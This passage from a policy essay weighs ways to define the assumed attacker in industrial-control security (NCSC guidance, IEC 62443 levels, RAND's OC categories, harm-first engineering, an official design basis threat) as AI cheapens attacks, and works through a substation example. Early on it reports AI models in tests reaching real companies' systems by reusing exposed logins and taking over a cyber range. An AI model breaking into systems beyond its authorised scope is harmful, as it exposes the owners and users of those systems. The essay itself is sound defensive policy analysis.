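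Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, gave the main argument for this approach in November. He said the risk is rising "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because attackers can now find and use long-tolerated weaknesses on a much larger scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Tests of AI models in the summer of 2026 provide some evidence for this. Several models reached real companies' systems by mistake, and most got in by basic means such as reusing exposed logins (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

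The NCSC asks for repairs within hours at the internet-facing edge. OT owners have to schedule outages weeks ahead, but a substation's owner can usually restart a firewall without opening a breaker. By contrast, the North American grid rules give owners of larger sites 35 days just to check whether new patches exist, and they set no such deadline for low-impact sites.

A more serious problem is that basic measures come with no stated point at which they are sufficient, so an owner could do everything on the list and still not know whether it was enough for a chemical plant. Zero Energy followed many recommended practices, and two models still took it over. The NCSC warns against treating that as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, and thinks such attacks would probably be detectable. But it considers it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models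 could break into some British company networks, particularly those that do not meet the government's basic security schemes.

### A higher minimum for connected sites

Since 2024, ISA has called for SL 2 to be the minimum for products. A regulator could extend this to sites by requiring SL 2 at any pumping station, substation or crane that someone can reach from outside, whatever attacker its owner assumes. The North American grid rules already use outside connections to decide which small sites must meet extra requirements.

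With a minimum, no one has to judge that skilled attackers take no interest in small towns, which is the judgement AI has made least reliable. A minimum also reduces the harm that weak security at one site can do to others. If one intruder can try the same login at 200 sites, a careful owner still suffers when the other 199 go down, because they all share a grid and repair crews. Manufacturers would have a reason to stop selling SL 1 products for connected sites, since few buyers could use them.

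The first difficulty would be the supply of equipment, since about two thirds of the products on ISASecure's list would fall below a minimum of SL 2. Owners could put a gateway in front of weaker products, but gateways cost money too, and the owner of a village pumping station would have to pay for them on the same schedule as a city.

SL 2 may also be too low a minimum, because it still lets a supplier log in from outside with only a password. A regulator could address this by requiring SL 2 in general and SL 3 for logins and device identification. That would fit today's attackers better, but it would still be a fixed minimum that somebody would have to raise again.

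### An attacker defined by staff, time and money

RAND, an American research organisation, put numbers on attackers in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study of how AI companies can stop thieves from copying their models. It drew on interviews with 32 experts and sorted operations into five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reproduce the definitions:

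| Category | Comparable to | Time | Budget for the operation | What the attackers already have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | one person with limited professional expertise | several days | up to $1,000 | nothing |
| OC2: opportunistic professionals | one broadly capable person | several weeks | up to $10,000 | personal attack tools and servers |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | ten experienced professionals | several months | up to $1 million | major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access |
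| OC4: leading state groups | 100 people from several professions | a year | up to $10 million | vast infrastructure and a state's help |
| OC5: a top state's highest priorities | 1,000 people years ahead of public knowledge | years | up to $1 billion | access built up over decades |

Each category has a matching security level, so an owner who wants protection against OC3 looks up the measures for level 3. The figures supply some of the quantities missing from IEC 62443, so an owner, an insurer and an inspector can debate specific numbers, such as ten people and several months, instead of the meaning of an adjective. RAND's own reason for the scheme was that organisations left to define their requirements reach "wildly different conceptions" of what robust security takes.

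The dollar figures are the first part of the categories that AI makes less reliable. At an assumed $100 an hour, the OC1 budget of $1,000 pays for ten hours of a specialist's time. It now also pays for five median runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's hardest range, at $168 each, and the OC2 budget pays for 59. An amateur who can get a model without safeguards could therefore stay within the OC1 budget and do work that used to need the staff of a higher category.

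Could someone simply adjust the threshold each year, as governments adjust pensions for inflation? The calculation is easy:

new threshold = old threshold ÷ how many times cheaper the same attack has become

The last number varies too widely to write a rule around. In AISI's two price comparisons, the same tasks became 2.5 times cheaper in one case and 45 times cheaper in the other within four or five months. The adjusted threshold for OC2 would be $4,000 or about $220, depending on the comparison used.

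RAND's wording offers a solution, because each category covers operations "roughly less capable than or comparable to" a certain team. A rule-maker could define that team permanently as ten experienced professionals working for several months in 2024 without AI. An amateur who could match that team by using a model would then count as OC3, whatever the model costs. This seems to me the best reading of the categories, but it will be hard to maintain because once every professional works with AI, there will be no such team left to compare a new model with.

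RAND's scale also has limits unrelated to AI. It reduces funding, skill, staff and access to a single ranking in which each category includes everything below it. An expert attacker without money fits this ranking and the IEC levels about equally badly. RAND puts disgruntled employees in OC3 with criminal syndicates because stopping either takes a similar investment, although the measures needed only partly overlap. RAND also warns that the price of an attack is misleading for states, which build a tool once and reuse it at little extra cost.

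The feasibility scores behind the levels describe a single operation, and RAND notes that the chance of at least one success rises with many attempts. This matters a lot for small sites. An attacker who tries 200 similar substations, with a 2% chance of success at each, has a 98% chance of getting into at least one (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰), assuming the attempts are independent.

### Harm first, with the intruder already inside

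Critics of the IEC levels object to ranking sites by their attackers at all. A training module from PERA, a website on industrial system design, calls the levels "academically elegant but practically useless in the field" because they make plant operators act like intelligence analysts and guess who will attack. Waterfall Security's *The Essential Guide To ISA IEC 62443* makes the same complaint. It instead asks owners to assume that an intruder could make every computer in the plant misbehave, and then to identify which results would be unacceptable.

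Waterfall compares a mountain distillery that makes one batch of gin a year with a 600-megawatt gas power station. An intruder who misused the power station could cut off thousands of customers, endanger people near the machinery and destroy turbines or transformers that take a very long time to replace. The power station therefore needs a higher security level than the distillery, whether the intruder is an amateur or a government.

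Waterfall's distillery example still depends on an assumed attacker. A spoiled batch could bankrupt the distillery, which is the worst outcome for its owners, so Waterfall explains the lower need for protection by saying that they worry more about competitors and ransomware groups than about states. Waterfall also sells one-way gateways, which its method tends to recommend. Its criticism applies better to how people use the standard than to the whole standard, because part 1-1 tells owners to consider consequences too, and Waterfall says many practitioners forget this. It also reports that Eric Cosman, as chair of the committee behind the standard, said the security levels were being re-evaluated because of such problems.

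Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, has the most developed procedure, called consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering. *Cyber Risk Assessment Methodologies*, a talk for chemical engineers, compares it with part 3-2 of IEC 62443. It has four phases:

1. The owner and the engineers list the worst events that misuse of the control system could cause, and keep only the few that the organisation might not survive.
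2. They trace every device, document, supplier and employee that each event depends on.
3. They work out how an attacker would bring the event about, including what the attacker would have to know and reach.
4. They change the plant so that the event cannot happen, or so that staff can notice it and recover in time.

The main advantage is that an overheated transformer burns in the same way whoever attacked it, so a study from 2021 may still identify the right transformer in 2031, even if all its assumptions about attackers are wrong. The third phase goes out of date faster because it depends on what attackers can learn. If a team decided in 2021 that attackers couldn't cause an event because only two employees understood the process, the PLCBench results would be a good reason to repeat that phase.

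However, the method takes experienced engineers weeks or months, and small utilities have few of them. It also looks at one organisation at a time. Intruders reached a Polish heat plant through a wind farm, but an analysis of the wind farm alone would probably not have found an event worth studying. Listing the worst events also does not show the owner how to handle the many moderate ones, which may be most of what large numbers of amateurs using AI cause.

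### An official attacker with a review date

The US nuclear regulator defines the attacker that plants must defend against, called the design basis threat, and mock attacks test plants against it. Since 2007 the definition has explicitly included a cyberattack. No regulator of ports, railways, vehicles or the wider grid has publicly adopted anything similar. The closest request was for a study of intrusions at low-impact grid sites, which FERC declined.

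For small sites, such a description might assume that five people with ordinary computer skills, an open-weight AI model, one stolen supplier login and 60 days strike thirty sites in one night. This invented example covers access, number of targets and time, which the IEC levels leave out. The description would also be dated, and the authority could review it every year, or sooner if a trigger occurred, such as an open-weight model completing a range like Zero Energy. The NCSC expects open models to reach comparable ability during 2027, so that trigger might occur soon.

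An official description of the assumed attacker also determines who pays for defence. Federal rules do not require the owner of a nuclear plant to build defences specifically against an enemy of the United States, which leaves that job to the government. No such limit exists for a town's waterworks. Its owner has not been told whether to plan for a foreign intelligence service, and so may either spend far too much or give up and not plan for any attacker.

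The usual objection is that this process is too slow, and nuclear history partly supports it. After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC ordered plants to defend against a stronger assumed attacker in April 2003 and put that description into its regulations in 2007. The order came much faster than the rule, but 19 months is still a long time when open-weight AI models trail the best ones by about half a year. Owners also can't rebuild whenever the text changes. A workable version would have to separate requirements that apply at once, such as limits on who may log in from outside, from those that apply when the owner next replaces equipment.

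Nuclear-style testing would be harder to copy. About 1,673 owners have duties under the new rule for low-impact grid sites. Testing each owner with one mock attack every three years, as at nuclear plants, would mean about 558 attacks a year, or more than two every working day. Many owners have dozens of sites, so testing every site would take many more. Regulators would probably have to test a sample. A separate RAND study of how nuclear, chemical and health-care regulators enforce security found four necessary elements: capable institutions, requirements, checks and penalties. A written description of the attacker provides only part of the requirements.

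Using AI tests as triggers also risks false alarms. A model might solve a range because of an error like the misconfigured router in Zero Energy, and thousands of owners would then have to act. I still prefer an occasional false alarm to a description with no date, provided the first response is cheap.

### One substation under five assumptions

One example is an unstaffed substation with four 230-kilovolt lines that supplies 60,000 people. A control room operates its breakers over a private radio link. The manufacturer of the protective relays (devices that disconnect a line when something goes wrong) logs in over the internet with a password. The controllers date from 2014. The site has 2,800 points, which makes it low impact under the North American rules.

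The table shows the main controls that each approach would lead to. These are judgements about an invented site. The owner has chosen OC3 as the attacker defined by resources, and the official attacker is the group of five described above.

| Control | Faster basics | Minimum of SL 2 | OC3 attacker | Harm first | Official attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second factor for the supplier's login | yes | no | yes | supplier no longer logs in | yes |
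| Firewall repairs within hours | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Devices check who is sending commands | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Insider and supplier checks | no | no | yes | no | supplier only |
| One-way gateway for readings | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Hard-wired interlocks | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Practised recovery by hand | yes | no | no | yes | yes, at thirty sites at once |
| Mock attacks | no | no | no | no | yes |

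Every approach except the plain SL 2 minimum draws attention to the supplier's login, which is also easy to fix. The owner can keep the connection switched off and turn it on for an hour when the supplier calls. This protects against most outsiders, whatever anyone assumes about them.

OC3 does not cover practised recovery, because RAND designed its levels to prevent theft, and a company cannot get a stolen model back by switching something on by hand. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list insider-threat programmes, network segmentation and supply chain checks among the measures at their third level. All of these would help the substation, but an owner who copied the list would neglect recovery in the hours after a successful attack. The owner could still use RAND's assumed attackers and choose different controls.

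The two most expensive entries are probably the device checks and the interlocks, because both involve the old controllers. Device checks stop false commands from a stranger, but not from an intruder who controls the control room's own computer. An interlock blocks a dangerous combination of switches even when the command comes from the right place. Neither prevents someone who has taken over the control room from causing a simple blackout, because opening a breaker is a normal operation. After such a blackout, the substation needs someone who can drive out, cut the link and close the breakers again.

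Assuming the official attacker changes the recovery plan more than it changes any other control. Under the other approaches, the utility can plan to send its two experienced switching crews to this substation. But if thirty sites fail on the same night, each crew has fifteen to visit. At three hours per site, including the drive, the last customers would wait 45 hours.

### Controls that depend least on skill

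Some engineering controls work about equally well against an amateur, a criminal group and a future AI model. Waterfall Security recommends them to power stations because they rely less on software that may have flaws.

A one-way gateway, or data diode, is hardware that can send data in only one direction, for example with a light source on one side and only a light sensor on the other. The substation's readings can leave, but no command can return through it. Data diodes have a good reputation even as a defense against the most capable states. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* relies on them in a design for protecting AI models from such attackers, and accepts limited connectivity and fixed software in exchange.

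That restriction may be too severe for an unstaffed substation. The control room needs to send commands in, so a one-way gateway cannot protect its main link unless the owner gives up remote control. The gateway suits the supplier's link better. The supplier could monitor the relays remotely but would have to send a technician to change anything, and an attacker could possibly get in through the technician's laptop.

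Hard-wired interlocks use switches and wiring to prevent a dangerous action. A disconnector, for example, is a switch that cannot safely interrupt a heavy current, so an interlock keeps it closed until the breaker beside it has opened. An intruder cannot override the wiring from a computer. But an interlock designed for accidents may have the same kind of gap as the tank in PLCBench. Each change to the wiring also needs an electrician and often an outage.

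Manual operation helps after everything else has failed, but its main drawback is the number of staff it requires. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person at one site around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before holidays and illness. Thirty substations would need 126 people. Most utilities removed those jobs when they automated, and the remaining staff may never have run a site by hand.

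These controls become more valuable when the future attacker is uncertain. Suppose, in an invented example, that the substation has a 4% chance each year of an attack that cuts the supply for 24 hours. Better logins and monitoring stop three quarters of such attacks today. Practised manual recovery doesn't stop any attacks, but it shortens the outage to 6 hours.

| Protection | Expected outage per year today | If attackers get past the logins twice as often |
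|---|---|---|
| None | 4% × 24 hours = 58 minutes | 58 minutes |
| Logins and monitoring | 1% × 24 hours = 14 minutes | 2% × 24 hours = 29 minutes |
| Manual recovery | 4% × 6 hours = 14 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Both | 1% × 6 hours = 4 minutes | 2% × 6 hours = 7 minutes |

The two protections look equally good today, but manual recovery keeps more of its value as attackers improve. It still loses some, because it does not reduce the number of attacks, and an intruder who destroys equipment can make the outage much longer than 6 hours.

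### Old equipment and 48 hours by hand

Only 15% of respondents to a SANS survey said that their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours. The IT Nerd (2026) reports in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* that the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group of security companies and equipment makers, cites this figure in *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*. Some of the other 85% could presumably keep part of their service going. The true share may be lower than 15%, though, because people tend to be optimistic about a plan they have never tried.

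Data on ransomware also suggest that 48 hours is often too short. Using data collected by Dragos, Lee (2026) reports in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* that companies with thorough monitoring of their OT contained ransomware in five days on average, against 42 days across the industry. A plant that can run by hand for two days would reach its limit three days before even the average well-monitored company had contained the attack. Lee runs Dragos, which sells OT monitoring. Companies that buy it probably take more care in other ways too, so monitoring alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

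The coalition published its report on 17 November 2026 with 18 recommendations. It wants stronger requirements for manufacturers to build security in from the start, protection for old equipment that nobody can patch, and money for utilities that cannot afford the work. It also asks policymakers to prioritize keeping services running during an attack, and to bring AI developers, government and infrastructure operators closer together. In the substation table's terms, the coalition combines a higher minimum with some of the recovery measures that come from considering harm first. Its members would sell part of what it recommends, but small waterworks do lack money.

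John Strand, who owns the American company Black Hills Information Security, agreed with all of the advice but doubted it would help much. He told The IT Nerd that organisations had needed it 15 or 20 years ago. Some old systems are hard to replace, and some cannot even be separated from the rest of the network without serious trouble. Many owners protect them with complicated workarounds that the people who write standards seldom see.

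This is a real obstacle to every approach that depends on the equipment. The substation's controllers from 2014 may not be able to check who sends a command, so a minimum of SL 2 would mean replacing them or putting a gateway in front of them. Fitting an interlock means taking lines out of service one at a time. Strand's objection applies much less to the supplier's login, a tested backup or a rehearsal of manual switching. These don't require changing the old controllers, so an owner who cannot do the expensive work this year has little excuse for postponing them.

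A rule could account for the difference by giving each control its own deadline: days for a login, a year for a rehearsal, and the next planned outage for new wiring. It would also have to specify what the owner must do in the meantime, because a deadline of "at the next replacement" might not arrive until 2040.

### AI on the defenders' side

All five approaches would be easier to carry out if AI helped owners as much as it helps attackers. In software, AI already helps owners a great deal. Horne noted that the Linux kernel project alone repaired more than a thousand flaws in one month, as Martin reported in November, and that AI lets people find and fix flaws faster than ever. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with the NCSC, describes uses such as hardening systems and detecting threats.

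Victor Wieczorek of the security company GuidePoint told Alspach (2026), in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*, that there might be only 12 copies of a certain OT control system in the world. No security company would build a product for 12 customers, but AI agents could adapt protection to each of them. This would make compensating countermeasures, and therefore a higher minimum level, much cheaper.

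Rare equipment becomes cheaper to attack for the same reason. Wieczorek put the effort at "$3 and three minutes" with a language model, even for code that the attacker can never use again. That is more a figure of speech than a measurement, and Forescout's experiment cost far more. But Wieczorek is right that the cost is falling, which reduces the protection a utility gets from owning unusual machines.

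Owners already have the drawings, the program files and staff who know what each valve does, while an intruder has to steal this information or work it out. Owners could make more use of this advantage. An AI model given those documents could draft much of the second phase of Idaho's method, which traces what each bad event depends on, for engineers to check. Small utilities might then manage a study they could not otherwise afford. Nobody has yet published good evidence of how well this works, and gathering all the plant's sensitive information in one place would give intruders a new target.

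Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Chismon cited security researcher Halvar Flake's saying that attackers have technical problems and defenders have political ones. An attacker's model can try a hundred commands and fail at 99, but if a defender's model wrongly cuts the control room's link to a substation, the operator can no longer monitor the lines and someone is held responsible. OT owners therefore have good reason to let AI search, sort and advise before they let it act.

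NCSC New Zealand similarly recommends that people with experience of the system guide the search for flaws, check the results, filter out false alarms, and repair the causes of whole groups of flaws. A small waterworks may not employ anyone with that experience, so AI that finds more flaws than anyone there can check could add to the queue of repairs without making the pumps safer.

So far, neither attackers nor defenders have clearly gained the advantage. Software makers were issuing patches at record rates in September, and Martin reported no comparable rise in attacks then or in early November. Defenders may be keeping up, or attackers may be slow to change their methods. Lee warns owners who build AI into the plant itself to record what depends on it and keep the ability to operate without it. For example, a utility that uses AI to monitor its substations at night still needs someone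 who can close a breaker by hand.
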